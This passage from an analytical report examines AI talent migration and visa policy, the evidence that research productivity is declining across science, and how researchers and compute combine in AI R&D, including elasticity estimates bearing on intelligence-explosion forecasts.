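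A much larger data set seems to show a rapid exodus of workers with first degrees from China. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Marino Lazzaroni, 2026) uses public professional profiles of 1.6 million technical AI workers outside China. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of the AI workforce with a first degree from China fell from 10.6 to 7.7 percent in the United States, from 15.3 to 10.8 percent in Singapore and from 6.2 to 4.5 percent in France.

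These drops are too steep to accept without question. If no Chinese-trained workers had left or entered the United States, the whole AI workforce would have had to grow by 38 percent to lower the share that much. If the workforce had stayed the same size, more than a quarter of the Chinese-trained workers would have had to leave, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 2.3 percent a year among leading researchers. Changes in which profiles the data company collected, or in how the analysts classified them, could explain part of the difference.

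### The fall in migration to the United States

According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent drop in the latest year. This wording describes arrivals, but the accompanying chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which fell 92 percent from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) presents the 89 and 80 percent figures beside the same chart.

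The figures are consistent if they all refer to net flow, which would have been about 236 in 2017, 324.6 in 2022, about 130 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. This is only a plausible reading, because Stanford HAI does not print the values for 2017 and 2024. If the percentages refer to arrivals, reconciling them with the chart also requires knowing how many people left.

Net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. If 500 people arrive and 175 leave, the net gain is 325. If arrivals then fall by 20 percent, to 400, and departures rise to 374, the net gain falls by 92 percent, to 26.

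The chart gives 12-month rolling averages, and its figures appear to be people per month, because every value for 2025 is a whole number divided by 12. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 AI authors and inventors a year at the peak and 312 in 2025. Those gains equal 1.8 percent and 0.14 percent of the 220,520 already working there. Even at its peak, this migration was far too small to account for the growth in papers and company staff.

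The data probably miss many moves. The 2025 net flows for all 21 countries sum to a gain of about four people. A total near zero would be expected if the data mostly record moves among those countries, since each arrival in one is a departure from another. In that case, researchers who come straight from China would hardly appear.

The data are also likely to miss recent moves, because Zeki, which supplies them, assumes that people stay in their last known country until their profiles show otherwise. This pulls the latest flows towards zero. In April 2025 Zeki's annual report put the United States at the "break even" point, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*, but the later series implies a net gain of about 130 a month for 2024. Late profile updates could explain the difference, though the two reports also cover different numbers of people. If late updates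 are the reason, the figure for 2025 may rise as well.

Other evidence supports a slowdown but does not confirm its size. The BCG Henderson Institute, part of a consulting firm, counted more than 32,000 foreign AI workers entering the United States over three years and found that arrivals had recently fallen. However, BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the United States widened its lead as a destination for highly skilled workers overall.

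### Visa rules

Most of the measured fall came before American visa policy became stricter in 2025, so the policy was not the main cause. On the reading above, net flow had already dropped from about 325 to 130 a month by 2024. The BCG Henderson Institute also finds the decline began before the policy changes, and attributes it to slower hiring and less movement between countries generally.

The best-known change came in September 2025, when the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Pal and colleagues' data end that month, so they cannot show its effect. The fee matters little to a frontier lab competing for the best-paid researchers, who earn many times that amount each year, but a university or a small start-up would find it much harder to pay.

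Restrictions on students may matter more in the long run. The administration stopped issuing student visas to people from certain countries. It also proposed fixed limits on how long international students may stay, which could make it harder for them to use a programme that lets graduates work for up to 36 months. Pal and colleagues report that arrivals of Indian students fell by 46 percent in a year and arrivals of Chinese students by 26 percent. About two thirds of American master's graduates in AI-related software subjects are not US residents.

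Most of the effect on research would come later, because a student who stayed away from the United States in 2025 might have finished a master's degree in 2027 or a doctorate after 2030. Some of these students will become researchers in other countries, so the world's research workforce will shrink by less than the American one.

### India, Europe and the Gulf states

India's rank depends heavily on who counts as an AI worker. Pal and colleagues find that the United States has the most people who develop or apply deep learning, while India has the most software and data professionals, whom they count separately. Bengaluru has more than 207,000 AI professionals of all kinds, over twice as many as any American city.

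Sources disagree about whether Indians are still leaving. Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) predicted that India would become a "consumer, not a provider" of AI talent that year. In figures Zeki later supplied to Stanford HAI, India still had the largest net loss of the 21 countries in 2025, about 203 people, but this was far fewer than a few years earlier. Yet Pal and colleagues found that the Indian-trained share of the American AI workforce rose from 15.6 to 19.0 percent between 2024 and 2025. Both findings could be true if most of the Indian-trained newcomers were engineers who had not published research or released models. BCG finds that skilled people moving to India come mainly from the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, and takes this as a sign that they are returning Indians.

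Europe's position has changed less than talk of an American brain drain suggests. Pal and colleagues report that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the reverse, for the first time in years, and describe Germany and the Netherlands as emerging hubs. But in Zeki's narrower data, Germany lost 29 people in 2025 and the Netherlands lost 22. Britain gained 62, and the ten European countries together gained only about 51. These numbers are tiny compared with Germany's 48,520 AI authors and inventors.

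European governments have been trying to attract more foreign workers, with mixed results. In France, visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9 percent in 2025, and a visa category that includes scientists grew by only 1.4 percent. The trade agreement that the European Union and India reached in January 2026 comes with a framework for Indian professionals to work in 17 kinds of services, including information technology and research. The agreement had not taken effect by April.

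The Gulf states started with far fewer AI researchers than the United States but are growing faster through migration. In 2025 the UAE gained about 31 AI authors and inventors this way and Saudi Arabia gained 37. Each gain was roughly 1 percent of the number already in the country, about seven times the American rate. Indian-trained workers make up a third of the UAE's AI workforce. AI World analysed NeurIPS 2025 papers by institution and named the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, founded in Abu Dhabi in 2019, as one of the few standouts outside China and the United States. The UAE and Saudi Arabia together still have about 6,500 AI authors and inventors, slightly fewer than Singapore.

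## Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find across science and technology

Many technologies have longer and better records of research effort than AI does. In 2020 Bloom and colleagues published the best-known study of these records, covering computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the US economy. In almost every case research effort had grown many times over, while the percentage rate of improvement had stayed the same or fallen.

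### The measurements

Effort here means the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by a wage. In an example from the economist Matt Clancy's OECD essay, subtitled *A short review of the evidence*, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when scientists earn $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when they earn $80,000. Its effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years. If salaries take half the budget, it employs 500 people in both years, but its budget for equipment and materials rises from $10 million to $40 million. Constant effort can therefore mean a fixed staff with a growing equipment budget.

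Computer chips are the clearest case. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. That rate held from 1971 to 2014. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms and found that the effective number of researchers grew 18-fold over that period. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by 94 percent. That is just under 7 percent a year, so it halved about every ten years.

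Crop yields grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while the effort to raise them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by years of life saved and effort by the number of research papers or clinical trials. They measured companies' progress by sales, employment, sales per employee and stock market value, and the whole economy's by total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

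| Area | Progress | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip doubled every two years | 18-fold | About 7% a year |
| Crops, 1969–2009 | Yields grew 1.5% a year | 6-fold to 24-fold | About 4.5 to 8% a year |
| Companies | Growth in sales, staff or market value | — | About 8 to 10% a year |
| US economy since the 1930s | Productivity growth flat or slower | 23-fold | About 5% a year |

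At the economy-wide rate of decline in research productivity, the United States must double its research effort about every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund found similar declines among companies in China and Germany. A Japanese study of several countries and industries also found that research productivity fell between 1996 and 2015, with some exceptions.

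### Explanations for the decline

The most popular explanation for declining research productivity is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, but it also has the least direct evidence. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, know of no study that directly ties slower growth to a larger stock of knowledge. Economists instead choose the value of β in Jones's equation that fits the data, and some value always does. These values vary widely for something meant to be a single law, from 0.2 for chips to more than 3 for the whole economy.

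It is also unclear why research problems should get harder faster than the tools for solving them improve. The blog Nintil compares the particle physics laboratory CERN with Marie and Pierre Curie's laboratory. CERN's projects are far more complex, but its physicists also have computers and better materials.

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed that researchers face a growing "burden of knowledge". As a field matures, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and each can master only a smaller part of it. If so, researchers should start inventing later in life and work in larger teams. Jones found both trends in the data, as Fort and colleagues note. The trends fit the theory but do not prove it, since cheaper communication could also have led to larger teams. Jones drew pessimistic conclusions about long-run growth, though Shkliarevsky (2022) notes in *Is Our Research Productivity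 in Decline?* that Jones did not rule out a reversal.

Duplicated effort can explain some of the decline but not most of it. If λ, the exponent on research effort, is 0.75 instead of 1, an 18-fold increase in effort is equivalent to a ninefold one, and research productivity in chips still falls by 89 percent. Duplication could explain the whole decline only if λ were zero, meaning that the additional researchers contributed nothing.

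A growing field may also have to hire less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Researchers' share of the labour force tripled over roughly that period. The main cause in their model is the expansion of college education, which drew in people who would not have gone to college before.

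The estimate is based on earnings, on the assumption that pay reflects ability. People who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were weaker than average. Researchers' earnings also became more spread out, as one would expect if the field had begun to admit a wider range of people.

Two further checks in a 2026 supplement by Ekerdt and Wu support the same conclusion. Among Americans first surveyed in 1997, scientists and engineers had lower and more varied aptitude test scores than those in a group first surveyed in 1979, while scores in other occupations did not shift this way. Inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s received about 42 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the later inventors may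 have lacked experience rather than ability. The burden of knowledge would produce the same result if it makes the first years of a career less productive.

Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment should give less weight to weaker recruits, because they earn less. But it divides by the pay of graduates in general, and wider college entry would probably have lowered their average ability too, so the adjustment may miss much of the change. Even so, a 49 percent fall is only about one halving, while the economy-wide rate in the table implies more than four over the same 57 years.

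Weaker recruitment matters more for forecasts because its effect fades once researchers' share of the workforce stops rising, whereas harder ideas would keep slowing research indefinitely. When Ekerdt and Wu separated the two effects, the annual long-run growth rate predicted by Jones's model rose by half a percentage point, to 1.85 times the original prediction.

Clancy also lists institutional explanations, including an ageing scientific workforce, companies' retreat from basic science and the pressure on scientists to collect citations. These might have made matters worse recently, but they are less convincing as explanations for a decline that has been fairly steady since the 1930s in the economy-wide data.

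### Percentages or absolute gains

Many critics object to measuring progress in percentages. Between 1980 and 2008, total American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields grew from about 100 bushels per acre to 150, that annual gain fell from 1.5 percent of the yield to 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues would call this a fall in research productivity, while the critics would say that researchers were doing as well as ever.

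The objection looks even stronger for chips. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft of the paper, points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors as the first, so it hardly seems surprising that it needs more people. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors that each effective researcher added per year rose more than 100,000-fold, even though research productivity fell 94 percent by the percentage measure.

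Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages because, in standard growth models, income per person grows at a constant percentage rate only if technology does too. Their standard, constant percentage growth from constant research effort, is less demanding than it looks, because effort can count as constant even while the equipment budget grows.

The choice of measure matters much less for the economy as a whole. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and growth is no faster, so total factor productivity would have had to rise at least 23-fold for each researcher to add as much in absolute terms as in the 1930s. It rose far less. The same is true of crops if one counts only research aimed at raising yields, which grew at least sixfold while yields less than doubled. The objection is therefore strong for chips, but elsewhere research productivity has fallen by either measure.

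Another objection is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that transport improved because engineers invented cars, so a study of horse breeding would miss the progress. This objection applies less to the medical results, because antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy all count towards years of life saved. It also applies less to the company results, because a firm can profit from any technology. But a company's sales may also grow because it enters a larger market, and total factor productivity changes for reasons unrelated to research. The economist Dietrich Vollrath attributes part of the slowdown in total factor productivity growth since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving house less often.

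### Whose spending counts

The chip result could also depend on which companies an analyst includes. Intel dominates the spending data, and its research budget grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, compared with 2.4-fold at AMD. In the few years after 2016, according to Nintil, AMD's processors became about six times as fast on one test, while Intel's became only 1.5 times as fast. Intel may have become worse at research while ideas got no harder to find, but AMD had stopped making its own chips by then and may have learned from Intel's earlier work.

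To avoid this problem, Nintil reran the calculation using only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment. These firms work on fitting more transistors into a given space, so their budgets exclude most spending on chip design. Their research spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Dividing that spending by wages gives an eightfold rise in research effort, and adjusting for consumer prices instead gives a similar figure. If transistor counts kept doubling every two years, research productivity fell by about 10 percent a year, faster than in the original study.

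Transistor counts also leave out some of the results of research spending. Chip companies do a great deal of research on energy efficiency, for example, and Moore's Law doesn't measure those improvements. So the measured decline in research productivity is probably larger than the real one, but nobody has worked out by how much.

### Rising returns for companies

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) point out in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that American companies have increased their research spending, although one would expect managers to cut it if their research productivity really fell by 8 to 10 percent a year. They used Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate the return to research, meaning the extra revenue a firm earns from one more dollar of accumulated research, with the same labour and other inputs. The return had doubled since the 1970s, whether they assumed that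 research loses 10 or 30 percent of its value each year.

A doubling of the return on research needs explaining, because companies should keep adding research until the return falls to match the cost. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research both fell over the period, so neither explains the increase. Ando and colleagues conclude, largely by elimination, that research now becomes obsolete faster because rivals overtake it. For example, VisiCalc, the personal computer spreadsheet introduced in 1979, soon lost its lead to a program Lotus released in 1983.

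Research can bring high returns to companies but low returns to the economy. A firm with a slightly better product can take a rival's whole market, but its customers gain only the slight improvement. Faster obsolescence also reduces the value of past research. Spending $10 million a year maintains a stock of research worth $100 million if research loses 10 percent of its value annually, but only $50 million if it loses 20 percent. In another version of the paper, Ando and colleagues find that higher obsolescence has reduced research's contribution to productivity growth. This is close to what Bloom and colleagues measured, though the cause is different.

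### Ideas that do not become growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth will look like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who develop better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields would stagnate, and measured research productivity would fall even though the breeders had improved the seeds.

Fort and colleagues tried to separate the two steps by using patents as a measure of ideas. They linked patents to Census Bureau records of all American private companies with employees, and found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. Increases in spending also led to larger increases in patents. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent later obtained about 2.6 percent more patents. By the mid-2010s the figure was 4.8 percent.

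Earlier studies may have found a decline because they looked at too few companies. Patents per dollar did fall among publicly listed firms. Manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, dropped from 73 to 12 percent, so a study of manufacturing would miss most of the recent breakthroughs. Breakthroughs per research dollar roughly tripled, according to Asterisk, which makes it harder to argue that firms are simply patenting more trivial ideas.

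Patents are still an imperfect measure of ideas. Companies keep many ideas secret, and Fort and colleagues accept that these could be more important for growth and harder to find than the patented ones. They adjusted for changes common to all firms, such as looser standards at the patent office. They also checked whether patents had become less useful, and found that the link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker had not weakened.

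If firms still find ideas, something else must have slowed growth, and Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets. One study it cites found that the average firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate, but less productive firms gained market share. Another attributed a decline in competition mainly to lagging firms failing to catch up with leaders. Asterisk also notes that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, even as breakthroughs per dollar have risen.

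The essay relies on an April 2025 version of the patent study, and the May 2026 version only partly supports the essay's argument. A firm's own patents predict about as much growth as they used to. Factors that affect all firms are holding growth back, and Fort and colleagues suggest that one of these may be that firms benefit less from each other's ideas. That would be a problem with research as well as with markets, because the spread of ideas between firms is a large part of how research raises growth.

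### Papers, prizes and disruption

Scientific papers avoid the problem of markets, but they are hard to weigh against each other. The number of papers per author was stable for most of the twentieth century and has since risen slightly. Clancy's review covers several attempts to measure their importance instead:

| Measure | Trend |
|---|---|
| Nobel Prizes for discoveries published in the previous 20 years | Nearly 90% of awards before the 1970s, about 50% recently |
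| Scientists' choices between pairs of prize-winning discoveries | No clear preference for recent decades over the 1940s |
| Celebrated scientists as a share of the population | Rose from 1750 to about 1950, then fell |
| Share of citations that go to recent papers | Falling since the 1960s |
| Distinct phrases in a fixed sample of paper titles | Mostly rose from 1900 to 2005, then fell |

Each of these measures has an obvious weakness. Recognition takes time, for instance, so recent scientists may become more celebrated than they are now, and team research makes it harder to credit individuals. But the number of scientists has grown enormously since the 1940s, and none of them shows a matching rise in important discoveries.

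The best-known claim of this kind comes from Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents were becoming less "disruptive". A disruptive paper replaces the work it builds on, so later authors cite it without citing its sources. To calculate the score, take all the later papers that cite either the paper or its references. Let a be the number that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. Then

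disruption = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

With a = 10, b = 2 and c = 8, the score is (10 − 2) ÷ 20, or 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1. Park and colleagues calculated scores for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field, although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same each year.

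In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that faulty records had caused the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero and the paper automatically scores 1. Such records were more common among older papers, most of which did have references in their original form. If every paper with proper records scored 0.01, a drop in the share of records lacking references from 30 percent to 3 percent would lower the average score from about 0.31 to 0.04, a fall of 87 percent without any change in science.

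Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a separate problem. Reference lists have become longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a study and its sources, which lowers the study's score. Park, Leahey and Funk replied to Holst's group that a statistically significant decline remains after removing the papers without references. The dispute is now mostly about whether the remaining decline is large enough to matter. The original figure of more than 90 percent is not a safe measure of how far science has slowed.

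### What the two sides accept

Hardly anyone disputes the basic pattern that Bloom and colleagues found, in which constant percentage progress takes growing research effort. Clancy found few exceptions, and several of them ended at least a decade ago. Fort and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data, where research spending tripled after 1977 while sales per worker grew at a roughly constant rate.

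The disagreement is about whether ideas becoming harder to find is the cause, and Jones's equation shows which results conflict. When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more ideas over time but increases the total by a smaller percentage. If patents are a fair count of ideas, the rise in patents per research dollar is compatible with a β in that range, such as the 0.2 for chips. It is not compatible with the value above 3 for the whole economy, which implies that each researcher adds fewer ideas than before. Either patents overstate the supply of useful ideas, or much of the economy-wide decline has happened after the ideas left the laboratory.

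This uncertainty limits how useful evidence from other fields is for AI. With λ = 1, the return to research is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy, so a forecast for machine learning needs evidence from machine learning.

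## How researchers and computing power combine in AI research

Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort counts a dollar spent on equipment the same as a dollar spent on salaries. That may be a poor approximation in AI, where labs spend more on computing power than on people and may not be able to replace one with the other. Headcounts would be a good guide to research effort if ten times as many researchers could achieve nearly ten times as much with the same chips, but not if most of them would be waiting for chips.

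### From an idea to a released model

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as trial and error, in which people propose and program changes, then use computing power to test which ones help. One idea developed this way is the "mixture of experts", a network with many parts that uses only a few of them for each piece of text.

Proposing such a design and deciding whether it is worth testing take people's time but almost no computing power. Good judgement at this stage reduces the computing power needed later. Someone then has to write the code, and AI systems have made this step much faster.

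Researchers usually start with a small experiment. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of training from the number of operations, the speed of the chips and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, with Nvidia H800 chips running at a quarter of their maximum speed, a test of 10^20 operations costs about $225 and would take eight chips 14 hours. Researchers' time limits progress at this stage, because designing the test, fixing errors and interpreting the result can easily take longer than the run.

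Researchers judge many ideas by how they change pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so researchers need other tests for ideas about that stage.

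A small test can also mislead. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who saw only the small result might drop the idea. But on the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $22 million and occupies 10,000 chips for 47 days. A lab can afford few tests of that size, so computing power now limits the pace of research, and most ideas are tested at that scale late or not at all.

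The ideas that survive also have to work together, so labs test the combination in "derisking runs" before they commit to the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips. Extra staff can prevent mistakes during such a run but can do little to shorten it.

### What labs spend on each

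Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that staff accounted for about a third of the cost of developing leading AI models, and computing for most of the rest.

Later estimates separate the cost of the final training run from the cost of the work before it. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending using press reports about documents that the company had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for research and development (R&D) $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs for models released up to March 2025, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost about $500 million, which would leave about 90 percent of the total for other work.

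Several steps in this estimate are guesses. The documents dated from September 2024, so they included a forecast for the last quarter, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research". But the broad result would hold even if the errors were large. At the top of Epoch AI's ranges for number of chips, training time and price, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the total.

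Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

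Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one family of video models, whose training costs are uncertain. Excluding that family lowers the share to about 12 percent, which is an underestimate because the total still includes any experiments for the video models.

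The remaining 77 to 90 percent is an upper limit on experimental compute, since it also includes the cost of generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never release. These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations, because chips sit idle more often during research while staff fix failed jobs or prepare the next test.

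Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Its staff grew by a similar factor, so spending per employee changed little, though each dollar bought more computation. The compute used in a model's final training run is a poor guide to total R&D compute. OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 used less compute than its final run for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably used more.

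Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training, according to Epoch AI, which could not separate out staff costs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, Epoch AI reports. That spending includes compute for serving customers, so research compute may not have tripled.

### From cost shares to elasticities

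Budgets can be used to estimate an input's elasticity, which here is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 percent increase in that input. Under certain conditions, this elasticity equals the input's share of the cost.

Suppose a lab spends $35 million a year on researchers and $65 million on experimental compute. Hiring 1 percent more researchers costs $350,000, and buying 1 percent more compute costs $650,000. If an extra dollar added more research when spent on researchers, the lab could get more research for the same money by moving funds from compute to researchers. A lab that minimises its costs therefore divides its budget so that an extra dollar adds the same amount of research either way. If this lab has done so, 1 percent more compute must add 1.86 times as much research as 1 percent more researchers, because it costs 1.86 times as much.

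This gives the ratio of the two elasticities. To find their values, economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that 1 percent more of both inputs gives 1 percent more output. The two elasticities then sum to 1, so given their ratio, they must be 0.35 for researchers and 0.65 for compute, the same as their shares of the budget.

The rule fails if the lab cannot buy as much as it wants at the going price. During a chip shortage, a lab might be willing to pay twice the list price for more chips. Compute's elasticity would then be higher than its cost share, because its price would understate its value to the lab. Similar errors arise because labs sign contracts for computing power long before they use it, so this year's budget may reflect what managers expected two years ago.

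Accounting choices can also distort the staff and compute shares. The economists Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up only 40 percent of total pay at frontier labs. If the $35 million in the example is total pay, an analyst who counted only salaries would record $14 million and put the staff share at 18 percent instead of 35. Counting the final training run as research also inflates compute's share, since that run mostly applies finished ideas.

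A lab also benefits from ideas it does not pay for, such as those in academic papers. Its budget may therefore understate how much people contribute to the field's progress, even if it correctly shows how much one more employee would contribute to the lab.

Finally, cost shares indicate only the effect of small changes, such as adding 1 percent more researchers, and not the effect of large ones, such as having ten times as many.

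### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

The effect of a large change in the number of researchers or the amount of compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so a lab short of chips could hire more people to design better experiments and discard weak ideas before testing them. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input increasingly limits progress because somebody eventually has to run the experiments.

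Economists often use a formula that keeps σ constant. With L for researchers and K for compute, both measured relative to today's level, and equal cost shares to begin with, it is

research effort = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1. With ten times the researchers and the same compute, effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 1.8 times its old level. Even an unlimited number of researchers could only double effort, because the term for researchers shrinks to zero and leaves 1 ÷ 0.5. If σ = 1, the formula becomes the product L^0.5 × K^0.5, known as the Cobb–Douglas function.

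| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort with ten times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change |

Even if researchers and computing power are perfect substitutes, effort rises only 5.5-fold, because researchers supplied only half of it at the start. The figures also depend on new recruits being as good as existing staff and not duplicating their work.

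The row for 0.83 corresponds to an example in Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers makes software progress about 30 times faster. For a tenfold increase, 0.83 and 1 give similar results, so a lab could easily mistake one for the other in its own records, even though only 0.83 implies a ceiling.

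The value of σ also changes the condition for runaway progress. In the simplest model, the return to research, r, must be above 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds a fixed amount of experimental compute. If σ is above 1, the threshold stays at r = 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by the elasticity of labour must exceed 1, so r must be above 2 when labour and compute have equal shares.

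If σ is below 1, the growing supply of AI researchers eventually adds almost nothing. Runaway progress is then possible only if β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is negative. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a negative β would make progress accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI.

### Two opposite estimates from one data set

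Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a lab that can easily replace people with compute will do so when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent.

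Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and the labs shifted their spending towards it. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate accounts for the growth in model size. A test on a fixed number of chips may become less informative as released models get larger, so they replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its best model. If a lab has as much compute for research as one final training run uses, it can run one full-size experiment. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from tests a thousandth of that size, the same compute allows 1,000 experiments. Better algorithms do not raise this number, because they help the experiments and the final run equally.

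By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because the runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. Labs still shifted their spending towards experiments, which they would not have done if people could easily replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

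Random error is unlikely to explain the disagreement. With the larger of the standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report for each estimate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and has an upper limit of about 0.7 for the second, so neither interval includes 1. The answer depends almost entirely on whether researchers need experiments that grow with the frontier.

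Allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which is some evidence against the first version, because it should have made no difference if raw compute were the right measure. But the second version relies on worse data. Labs rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

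The one-third ratio also fits poorly with the later spending estimates. Whitfill and Wu used the training compute of released models, but at OpenAI in 2024 the rest of the R&D budget was more than nine times the cost of the final training runs. A constant error would not affect the result, because the method depends only on changes. But if labs have moved from one large run a year towards many experiments, both estimates could be wrong.

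The staff figures have similar problems. They come from PitchBook, a market-research firm whose counts can differ widely from press reports, and they do not separate researchers from sales staff. Whitfill and Wu therefore had to assume that the share of researchers stayed constant, which recent job openings at Anthropic and OpenAI make doubtful. Wages for many years come from job advertisements and salary websites. When labs expect rapid progress, they hire people and buy chips at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prices.

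Better data would help, and labs already have most of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the fraction of their R&D spending that goes to people, data, experiments and running AI systems for research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its computing power. Some theorists set the question aside. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves limits on experimental compute to future research.

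### Greenblatt's working assumption

Forecasters cannot wait for a good estimate, so some choose a value between the two extremes. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumes that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

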